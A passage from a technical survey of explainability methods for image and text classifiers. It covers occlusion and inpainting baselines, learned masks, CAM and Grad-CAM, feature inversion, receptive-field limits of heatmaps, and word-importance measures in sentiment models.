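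One possible solution is an inpainting model, a network trained to complete pictures. Lindl and colleagues describe a photograph of a band-aid for which LIME ranked the band-aid first with an inpainting model called LaMa, but not with any of eight simple colour fillings. They also used the features of an image network to measure how far the altered pictures were from real ones. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa and 30.5 with LIME's usual filling, the average colour of each region. An older inpainting model did worse than the average colour, at 56.5.

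But an inpainting model can put back what it is supposed to remove. In another of their photographs, LaMa redrew three hidden rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the hole with a text-to-image model, and masks at most half of the picture because the model often adds another object when the hole is larger. Picard and colleagues found that fillings which removed more information generally also made the pictures less like the training data, and that inpainting did not resolve this trade-off.

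### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

With a vision transformer, one can remove a region of an image without filling it with replacement pixels. The network divides the image into patches, typically 14 × 14 = 196 of them, and turns each into a token that includes the patch's position. Each layer updates every token using a weighted average of information from all the tokens. This works for any number of tokens, so one can delete the region's tokens and run the network on the rest.

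Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. It usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the prediction did change, it tended to change to a related class, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug". Removing the regions that LIME ranked as most important also changed ViT-S's predictions faster than removing random regions did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of vision transformers classifying the remaining patches correctly when ResNet-50 gets the masked picture wrong.

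These comparisons change both the network and the method of removal. *Keeping Parts Honest* compares two methods on the same ViT-B. Its explanations assigned contributions to parts of birds. These contributions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the effect of deleting the parts' tokens, and 0.81 with the effect of blanking their pixels. So the method of removal matters, though less than the contrast between ResNet-50 and ViT-S might suggest. With the larger ViT-g, the correlation for blanked pixels was 0.90.

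A model that answers questions about pictures allows a more direct check, because with the whole picture removed it should answer as if it had received only the question. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang et al., 2026) tested six removal methods on 100 yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-VL-4B. It measured how far the answer probabilities were from the text-only ones, with 0 meaning identical. It also scored each answer's reliance on text over the picture and checked whether the methods ranked the answers similarly.

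| Method of removal | Distance from text-only answer | Rank correlation with attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention masking | 0.37 | – |
| Average token | 1.38 | 0.947 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | 0.986 |
| Black picture | 2.72 | 0.986 |
| Blurred picture | 3.14 | 0.982 |
| Grey picture | 3.27 | 0.971 |

Attention masking, which stops the network from using the removed tokens, comes much closer to the text-only answer than any filling does. But the rankings hardly depend on the method. This is reassuring for comparisons between whole pictures, though it doesn't show that the ranking of patches within one picture is equally stable.

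Leaving patches out isn't completely neutral either. If a token gives four patches a weight of 1/4 each and we delete one, the other three get 1/3 each. Similarly, cutting an edge in the earlier four-node graph changed the scaling of the other edges.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a remedy that needs less computation. They show a brain scan on which a vision transformer switches its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches, although the tumour remains visible. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that the corrected predictions for masked scans match those for the complete scans. On medical data, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or modifying the transformer to ignore masked patches. However, the resulting attributions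 explain the corrected model rather than the original. The random masks used to fit the correction must also sometimes hide the tumour itself, so the correction may cancel some of the effect of hiding it, which an explanation should detect.

Some researchers replace patches instead of leaving them out, even for vision transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one by one, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results across black, average-colour and blurred fills.

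### Learning which pixels to remove

Instead of trying squares one at a time, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best set of pixels to remove together. They give each pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. With a constant colour μ as the filling, the altered pixel is

m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ

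With blur, the mask controls how strongly each pixel is blurred. Let S(m) be the probability of the class for the altered picture. Fong and Vedaldi minimise one of two expressions:

- Preservation: λ·Σ m(u) − S(m), which keeps the probability high while keeping few pixels.
- Deletion: λ·Σ (1 − m(u)) + S(m), which makes the probability low while removing few pixels.

The number λ sets the penalty for each pixel. For max(a, b), deletion removes both parts if λ is below 1/2, because the loss of 2λ is then less than the loss of 1 from removing nothing. Preservation keeps only one part, chosen arbitrarily. Comparing the two masks therefore reveals the redundancy that a sliding square misses.

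The search uses gradient descent, which adjusts the mask values in small steps, much as Simonyan and colleagues adjusted pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps per picture. Without further restrictions, the search often found patterns that fooled the network. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. Another had sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to remove. To prevent this, they used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it eightfold, penalised differences between neighbouring values, and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search.

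Editing a photograph can test whether the classifier relies on the part that a mask highlights. For a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask highlighted a spoon. Hiding the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar of sauce did, perhaps because the training pictures of this class contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

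The masks also located objects somewhat better than the sliding square, with a lowest error rate of 43.1% compared with 48.6%. But the sliding square did better when the test was whether the strongest point of the map lay on the object, scoring 44.5% compared with 37.5% for the masks. Fong and Vedaldi didn't expect to do well on such tests, because their method looks for a minimal region, which may be only part of an object.

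The result also depends on λ. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) instead fixes the area of the mask and finds the mask of that size that gives the highest score. Repeating this for several sizes gives the smallest region that reaches a chosen score. In one example, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

Dabkowski and Gal avoid a separate search for each picture by training a second network to predict the mask. It receives a picture and a class, and training adjusts its weights to minimise

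10·TV(M) + 0.001·AV(M) − log S(M) + 5·S(1 − M)^0.3

Here TV(M) measures differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV(M) is the average mask value. S(M) is the class probability with only the masked region kept, and S(1 − M) is the probability with that region removed, so the expression combines preservation and deletion. They trained the network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. In 30% of cases they supplied a class that was not in the picture and penalised any mask, because otherwise the network ignored the class and marked the most prominent object. They filled the removed region with either blur or a noisy colour, chosen at random, to keep the network from adapting to either.

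The trained network produces more than a hundred masks per second. Its masks for the classifier GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box in the middle of every picture. But Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network may have biases. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) found that an adapted version produced large masks that weren't very specific to the class. The classifier often remained confident in the correct class even when the mask was for a different one.

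### Introduced evidence

Dabkowski and Gal use the term "introduced evidence" for anything in the altered picture that affects the classifier but was not in the original. Fractional mask values make this problem worse. Suppose every pixel of a clear sky is 0.8 and the filling is 0. A mask that alternates between 1 and 0.9 removes almost nothing, but it turns the sky into stripes of 0.80 and 0.72, and the network may respond to them. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of a tabby cat that the classifier no longer recognises after a mask alters it in ways almost invisible to people.

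A hard mask, which allows only 0 and 1, can't produce such stripes, because each pixel either keeps its original value or takes the filling's value. Yuan and colleagues conclude that hard masks avoid introducing evidence because they add no new numerical values. This seems too strong for images. Jain and colleagues used a hard mask when they covered parts of images with black patches, and the patches led the classifier to predict crossword puzzles. Hard masks prevent only the evidence that comes from fractional mask values; the filling and the mask's outline can still add evidence.

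Hard masks are also difficult to train. If each pixel has a score s and is kept when s is above 0.5, a small change in s usually doesn't change the mask, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't improve the scores. Drawing each mask value at random, with probability p of keeping the pixel, doesn't solve this by itself, because the drawn value is still 0 or 1 and doesn't vary smoothly with p.

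Policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, get around this by adjusting the probabilities. The algorithm draws a mask, runs the classifier, and computes a reward, such as the class score minus a penalty for mask size. It then makes masks with high rewards more likely. Suppose that keeping a pixel gives a reward of 0.9, removing it gives 0.2, and the probability p of keeping it is 0.5. The average reward is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which rises with p at a rate of 0.7. The policy gradient estimates this rate as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the draw keeps the pixel and −0.2/0.5 = −0.4 if it removes it. These average to the correct 0.7, but each single estimate is far off, and with thousands of pixels the noise can require many draws. *Adversarial Policy Gradient for Deep Learning Image Augmentation* (2019) trains image masks in this way, although its purpose is to create better training data.

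The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces the random draw with a smooth formula. For a choice between keeping and removing a pixel, it is

m = σ( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / τ )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. For p = 0.7 and u = 0.4, m is 0.61 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. The formula gives m a gradient with respect to p, so ordinary gradient descent works again. As τ approaches 0, m approaches a hard choice that keeps the pixel with probability p, but the gradients become very uneven.

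At any temperature above 0, the mask is still slightly soft. Yuan and colleagues think such a mask largely alleviates the problem of introduced evidence but doesn't remove it. The straight-through version, which *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes for graphs, makes the masks strictly hard. It rounds m to 0 or 1 before running the classifier and uses the gradient of the unrounded formula in the backward pass. The gradient therefore belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the output.

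## Projecting hidden features back onto the image

Gradients and occlusion both treat a classifier as a function from pixels to a class score. Other methods start from the hidden features in between and work out which pixels they came from. They trace a single activation back to the pixels, add up the feature maps that support a class, or search for an image that produces the same features. Most of these methods assume that a feature at one position in a hidden layer describes the pixels at the same position in the image. This assumption doesn't always hold, but it is easy to overlook because the heatmaps usually look sensible.

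### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus trace activations with a deconvolutional network, which runs a trained image network in reverse. The image network alternates convolutions and ReLUs with max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. To examine one activation, Zeiler and Fergus run a photograph through the network, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and then reverse the layers one by one. Each layer takes up to three steps:

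- Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was and fills the rest of the region with zeros. This requires a record of where the maxima were in the forward pass. The recorded positions are called switches.
- Rectification sets negative values to zero, because the original feature maps contain none.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the layer beneath.

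Suppose a pooling region holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, and pooling passes on the 5. If a value of 3 comes back to this region, unpooling puts the 3 where the 5 was. The deconvolutional network has no weights of its own and needs no training.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set and projected each one back to pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns and to text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with maps that responded to dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The nine photographs for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

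Some of the structure in a projection comes from the switches, which are specific to each photograph. This may be why Springenberg and colleagues got nothing recognisable from the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling and so no switches. Zeiler and Fergus did check their projections against occlusion. They showed for three photographs that the activity of a feature map dropped strongly when the grey square covered the region that appeared in its projection.

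The projections also led Zeiler and Fergus to redesign AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, spurious patterns that arise from sampling too coarsely, because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. When they reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, the top-5 error on the validation set fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. The redesign was a practical success, but only part of it depended on the deconvolutional network, since anyone can display first-layer filters directly as small images.

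### Class activation mapping

A deconvolutional network explains one activation, while users usually want to know about a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for this purpose. Many image networks at the time ended in fully connected layers, which combine all positions of the feature maps with separate weights. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and used global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map Aᵏ with its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of the averages:

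S = Σₖ wₖ · average(Aᵏ)

Here wₖ is the weight that the network has learned for feature map k and the class in question. Since averaging is linear, one can also apply the weights first and average afterwards. The weighted sum before averaging is the class activation map:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏ(x, y)

The class score is the average of M over all positions, so each value of M is proportional to that position's contribution to the score. Here is an example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. The class weights are 3 and −1 for "dog", and −1 and 4 for "cat".

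| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for "dog" | CAM for "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The last row gives the class scores of 5 and 2. The same features produce different maps for the two classes, with the strongest evidence for "dog" at the top left and for "cat" at the top right. The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation. Each of the four values then covers roughly a quarter of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues mostly used maps of 14 by 14, where each value covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

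To locate objects, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Their version of GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% on the ImageNet validation set, compared with 50.6% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method on the original GoogLeNet. On the test set, extra rules for choosing boxes brought the error down to 37.1%. When trained with bounding boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet 26.7%.

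Averaging each feature map worked better than taking its maximum, which gave an error of 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is because an average rises with every informative part of the object that the network detects, while a maximum depends only on the strongest part.

### Grad-CAM

CAM works only for networks that go straight from average pooling to the class scores. Other networks have to be altered and retrained, and they then classify somewhat worse. For the network VGG, the top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

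αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ(x, y)

Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(x, y) )

The weight αₖ measures how much the class score would rise, on average, if the values in feature map k rose slightly. The ReLU sets positions that count against the class to zero. In a network to which CAM applies, the gradient at every position of feature map k is wₖ divided by the number of positions. In the example, the weights for "dog" are therefore 3/4 and −1/4, and the Grad-CAM values are 3, 0, 1.5 and 1. These are the CAM values divided by four, except for the negative value, which the ReLU replaced with zero.

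Selvaraju and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16. A localisation counts as an error if either the class or the box is wrong.

| Method | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 | Classification error, top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simonyan and colleagues' gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| CAM, altered network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |
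| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |

Grad-CAM does slightly better than CAM with one guess and slightly worse with five, even though its classifier makes fewer mistakes. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM outperforms all existing approaches at this task, which is true only with one guess. Its main advantage is that it works on unaltered networks, including those that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

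To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is low, but it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to Grad-CAM, since occlusion maps depend on what fills the covered area.

A more convincing example is a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures turned out to be biased, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Here the heatmaps only had to lead them to a hypothesis they could check in the data.

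### Feature inversion

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied how much of a photograph one can recover from its hidden features alone. Let Φ(x₀) be the features of photograph x₀ at some layer. They search for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)

where R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent. It uses no switches, so everything in the result comes either from the features of that one layer or from the penalty.

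In AlexNet, the images reconstructed from every convolutional layer were recognisable, though they became blurrier with depth. Images reconstructed from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For example, one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes. So most of the information about position survives up to the last convolutional layer and is lost soon after, which is a good reason for methods like Grad-CAM to use that layer.

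The final layer had an average inversion error of 8.5%, although its reconstructions looked least like the originals. The error is measured on features, not pixels, so the network represents these odd pictures in almost the same way as the photograph. With a much weaker penalty, the features matched even better but the images hardly resembled anything natural, so the penalty contributes a lot to what people recognise. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion, and it recovered colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities.

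Inversion alone does not explain a prediction. Zhou and colleagues object that it shows which information the features preserve but not how important that information is. For example, a network might preserve the colour of the sky without using it to recognise a dog.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, tie the inversion to a class. They don't search over all images, but only over mixtures of the photograph and a blurred copy, controlled by a mask like Fong and Vedaldi's. The mask is a weighted sum of the 512 feature maps of a late layer of VGG-19, rescaled and enlarged to the size of the picture. The search therefore adjusts only 512 weights, none of which may be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero. It has two stages:

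1. For 10 steps, it looks for a mask whose mixture has nearly the same features as the photograph at the last pooling layer. This finds all the prominent objects.
2. For another 70 steps, it adjusts the weights so that the class probability is high for the mixture and low for the opposite mixture, which blurs the highlighted region and keeps the rest.

The second stage combines Fong and Vedaldi's preservation and deletion, but the mask must be a combination of feature maps, which makes it hard for the search to find meaningless patterns that fool the network. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, the first stage highlighted both animals and the second highlighted only the requested one. This worked for "zebra" even though the network gave that class a probability of only 0.2%. The zebra map shows which region would count as evidence for a zebra, but it can't explain why the network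 predicted "African elephant".

Du and colleagues report a localisation error of 38.2%, compared with 48.1% for CAM, on a version of the task that scores only the box. The result depends heavily on which layer supplies the feature maps. Moving back one convolutional layer raised the error to 49.2%. In a test of whether the map's strongest point lies on the right object, the method scored 54.7%, about the same as Grad-CAM's 55.0%. It took 8 seconds per picture, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

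### Receptive fields and the position assumption

CAM, Grad-CAM and guided inversion enlarge a small map and lay it over the photograph. This makes sense only if the feature at each position depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. A feature's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one 3 by 3 convolution, 5 by 5 after two and 7 by 7 after three, because each layer combines neighbouring features from the layer before. Pooling and larger steps between filter positions make it grow faster. In a graph network, each layer likewise extends the receptive field to nodes one step further away.

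Mahendran and Vedaldi list the receptive fields for AlexNet, which takes pictures 227 pixels wide. The fields are 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 163 in the last convolutional layer, which has a grid of 13 by 13 positions. A heatmap from this last layer assigns each value to a patch about 17 pixels wide, which covers 0.6% of the picture, but a feature near the centre can depend on about half of the picture.

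*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the influence of pixels in a receptive field falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, the recognisable part of the result was also sometimes much smaller than the theoretical field. The position assumption therefore seems a reasonable but blurry approximation for these older networks.

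Hidden features seem to line up less well with the image in deeper networks. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) take the features at one position of the last convolutional layer and use gradients to change the photograph in small steps, pushing these features towards zero. They then look at which pixels have changed. When ResNet101, a 101-layer network, was given a photograph of a bear, some positions depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the feature map depended on the middle of the face. A shallower network didn't show this shift.

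Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type heatmaps are unreliable, but their evidence for this is a few pictures. Their method, adapted from one for fooling networks, finds pixels that could remove the feature if someone changed them deliberately. These may be a larger set than the pixels that produced the feature.

### Heatmaps that see through walls

The most direct test of CAM-type methods uses a network that can't use part of the picture. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 without any connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the later layers. The receptive fields of the remaining five rows cover most of the picture, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the cut.

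They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. Each picture in one set joins two ImageNet photographs, and an image generator made the pictures in the other. They measured each heatmap's strength in the dead zone relative to its strength over the whole picture. A perfect score is 0, and a uniform heatmap would score 49.

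| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the methods except HiResCAM highlight an animal that has no effect on the prediction. The cause is that they use a single weight for each feature map. Take the two feature maps from the CAM example, and suppose that the later layers compute the score from the top row only, as twice the values in map 1 minus the values in map 2. The gradients for map 1 are 2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, with an average of 1. For map 2 the average is −1/2. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole of each map by these averages:

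| Position | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks the bottom row as important, although that row has no effect on the score. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps, so the bottom row gets 0.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive in the dead zone of a simple untrained network, wherever the picture isn't black. This is less surprising than it sounds, because with random weights the weighted sum is as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU keeps only the positive values. The trained network is therefore stronger evidence than the untrained one.

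The problem arises only if the later layers treat positions differently, as VGG's fully connected layers do. In a network that ends in global average pooling, such as a ResNet, the gradient at the last layer is the same at every position, so averaging it loses no information, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

HiResCAM also makes a different error, which its perfect score doesn't reflect. Its heatmaps were blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture was unable to affect the network's output. The features in the top five rows lie over roughly the top 80 rows of pixels but can depend on pixels down to row 170. HiResCAM assigns all their credit to the area directly beneath them. So better weights don't make the position assumption true, although the pixels furthest away probably have little influence.

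The later *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also objects to averaging the gradient over a feature map, arguing that its variation is information about where the evidence lies, not noise. The method keeps this variation and combines layers of different resolution, which improves localisation of small objects. Shallower layers have smaller receptive fields, so including them might also reduce the other error.

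### Patches in a vision transformer

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers must choose what to use instead. *TextCAM* (2025) arranges the image-patch tokens in a grid and treats them as feature maps, but warns that the weights can be less stable because the tokens mix. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), other methods follow the attention weights, or the attention from a special class token to the patches. The review cautions that comparisons are ambiguous unless researchers define what each method explains.

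The position assumption is harder to defend here. Since every layer mixes information from all the tokens, each token's receptive field is the whole picture from the start. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) computes class scores at each position, much as CAM does, and measures how background activation changes when the object is hidden. In transformer-based models, it fell by 52 to 53 points. This suggests that many background tokens carried information about the object. If so, a heatmap would highlight background areas that contain no evidence themselves.

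Large transformers seem to use some patches to store information about the whole image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes earlier work which found that very large models do this in patches whose own content is redundant. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) calls these "rogue tokens" and says that they make the models harder to explain. The standard remedy is to train the model with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can hold this information instead. Registers may not be enough for larger models, and if the prediction draws on them instead of the patches, a heatmap over the patches may not show where in the image the evidence came from.

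## Word importance in text classifiers and language models

Researchers began to apply the image methods to text around 2015, mostly in sentiment classifiers, which predict how favourable a sentence from a review is. A sentence has far fewer words than a photograph has pixels, so deleting each word in turn takes little computation. But gradients are harder to interpret for text, because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can.

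### Derivatives of a sentiment score

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of hidden features, the hidden state, after each word. They compared a plain recurrent network with two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what the hidden state keeps and discards. One version reads only forwards, and the bidirectional version also reads backwards from the end of the sentence. They trained all three on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences in five grades from very negative to very positive. The plain network classified 42.9% of the sentences correctly, the forward LSTM 46.9% and the bidirectional LSTM 48.8%.

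Each word enters the network as an embedding of 60 numbers. The paper defines the saliency of each number e as |∂S/∂e|, where S is the class score. The map for "I hate the movie" has four rows of 60 cells, one row per word. But the published maps show the derivative of the training loss, which also depends on the scores of the other classes.

Most users want one score per word, so they have to combine the derivatives. Li and colleagues left the 60 cells side by side in their sentiment maps. For a second network, which they trained to reproduce its input sentence, they averaged the absolute values over each word's 1,000 numbers. Others take the length of the gradient vector, or its dot product with the embedding. The choice can reverse the ranking of two words, as in this example with two-number embeddings:

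| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Average absolute value | Length | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.4 |

The average and the length of the gradient measure how sensitive the score is to changes in the embedding. The dot product, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding, estimates how much setting the embedding to zero would lower the score. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found that the length did much worse than the dot product.

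For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency on "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none on the other words. The maps were less successful for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network, only the second clause had high saliency, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it just "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. So the first clause must have decided the result, despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives are too rough for such a nonlinear function. Saturation could produce this pattern, because a word as strong as "hate" may push the score to a level where small changes in the word no longer affect it.

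Li and colleagues' findings on negation and intensifiers come from plots of the hidden states for whole phrases, not from gradient maps. "A lot", "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened a few of the hidden state's 60 values, while negation reversed some of them, though less clearly. When they arranged phrases by the similarity of their hidden states, "not good" lay among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. The network had therefore learned something subtler than a fixed reversal for "not". These plots describe what the network computes for a phrase, but they don't show how much "not" contributed to a particular prediction.

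### Points in embedding space that are not words

The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each one as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space correspond to no token. A gradient describes how the model's output changes when an embedding moves slightly, usually to a point that is not a token.

Suppose each word's embedding is a single number x, with "good" at 1 and "great" at 2, and the model's score is x(3 − x). The gradient at "good" is 1, so a linear estimate predicts that replacing "good" with "great" will raise the score by 1, but both words score 2. The score rises to 2.25 at x = 1.5, between the two words, but no word has that embedding. Integrated gradients also computes gradients at such points, along the path from the baseline to the sentence's embeddings.

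Graphs have the same problem, since the derivative for an edge describes the effect of adding a small fraction of it. With text, one can at least look up the nearest real words in embedding space, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. This doesn't work for an edge, which can only be present or absent.

Deleting a word leaves only the embeddings of real words in the input, but the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical. Setting the word's embedding to zero keeps the other words in place, but the zero vector usually isn't the embedding of any word.

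### Erasing words, dimensions and hidden units

Erasure is the text equivalent of occlusion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to words, to single numbers in an embedding and to hidden units. Let S = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label, and let S₋ be the same quantity after erasing one part. The importance of the part is the relative change, averaged over examples:

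I = average of (S₋ − S) / S

The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but the published scores follow this version, in which a positive score means that erasing the part makes the prediction worse.

Dividing by S gives much more weight to confident predictions. A word's importance is 5.6 if erasing it lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, but only 2.3 for the same 0.4 drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

On the sentiment treebank, Li and colleagues averaged each word's importance over all the test examples that contained it:

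| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wonderful | 9.52 | 3.29 | 0.70 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

They conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of its gates. It was also the most accurate of the three, at 52.6% compared with 50.1% and 45.3%. But this formula gives larger scores to a network that assigns higher probabilities to correct labels, even if each word changes the probability by the same amount, so the table may partly reflect how confident each network is.

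Some words had negative importance, meaning the network did better without them. The lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review. Other words with negative scores were "skip" in a recommendation to skip work and see the film, and "best" in an ironic sentence. An absolute gradient can't identify such words because it discards the sign.

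To study single embedding numbers, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight word-level tasks, such as finding a word's part of speech, using pretrained embeddings of 50 numbers. With the GloVe embeddings, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, the 26th dominated instead. When they removed both and retrained again, importance spread over most of the others, and accuracy did not fall. A number could therefore be important to a trained network without being necessary for the task. Both numbers correlated with word frequency (R² of 0.55 and 0.27). Importance was also lower and more evenly spread in the higher layers, so removing any single hidden unit there did less damage.

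### The smallest set of words that flips the label

Erasing one word at a time misses redundant evidence, just as a sliding square does on a photograph of several seals. If a review praises a hotel room twice, deleting either remark may change nothing. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the predicted label. A review of 120 words has 2¹²⁰ possible sets, so they trained a second network to choose. It goes through the review and decides for each word whether to remove it. Its reward is

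(1/|D|) × [1 if the label changes, otherwise 0] − γ × (number of switches between keeping and removing within sentences)

Flipping the label by removing two words gives a reward of 1/2, while removing five gives 1/5. The second term encourages the network to remove whole phrases instead of scattered words. Each word is either removed or kept, so training uses policy gradients, as with hard masks on images. Training does not change the sentiment classifier.

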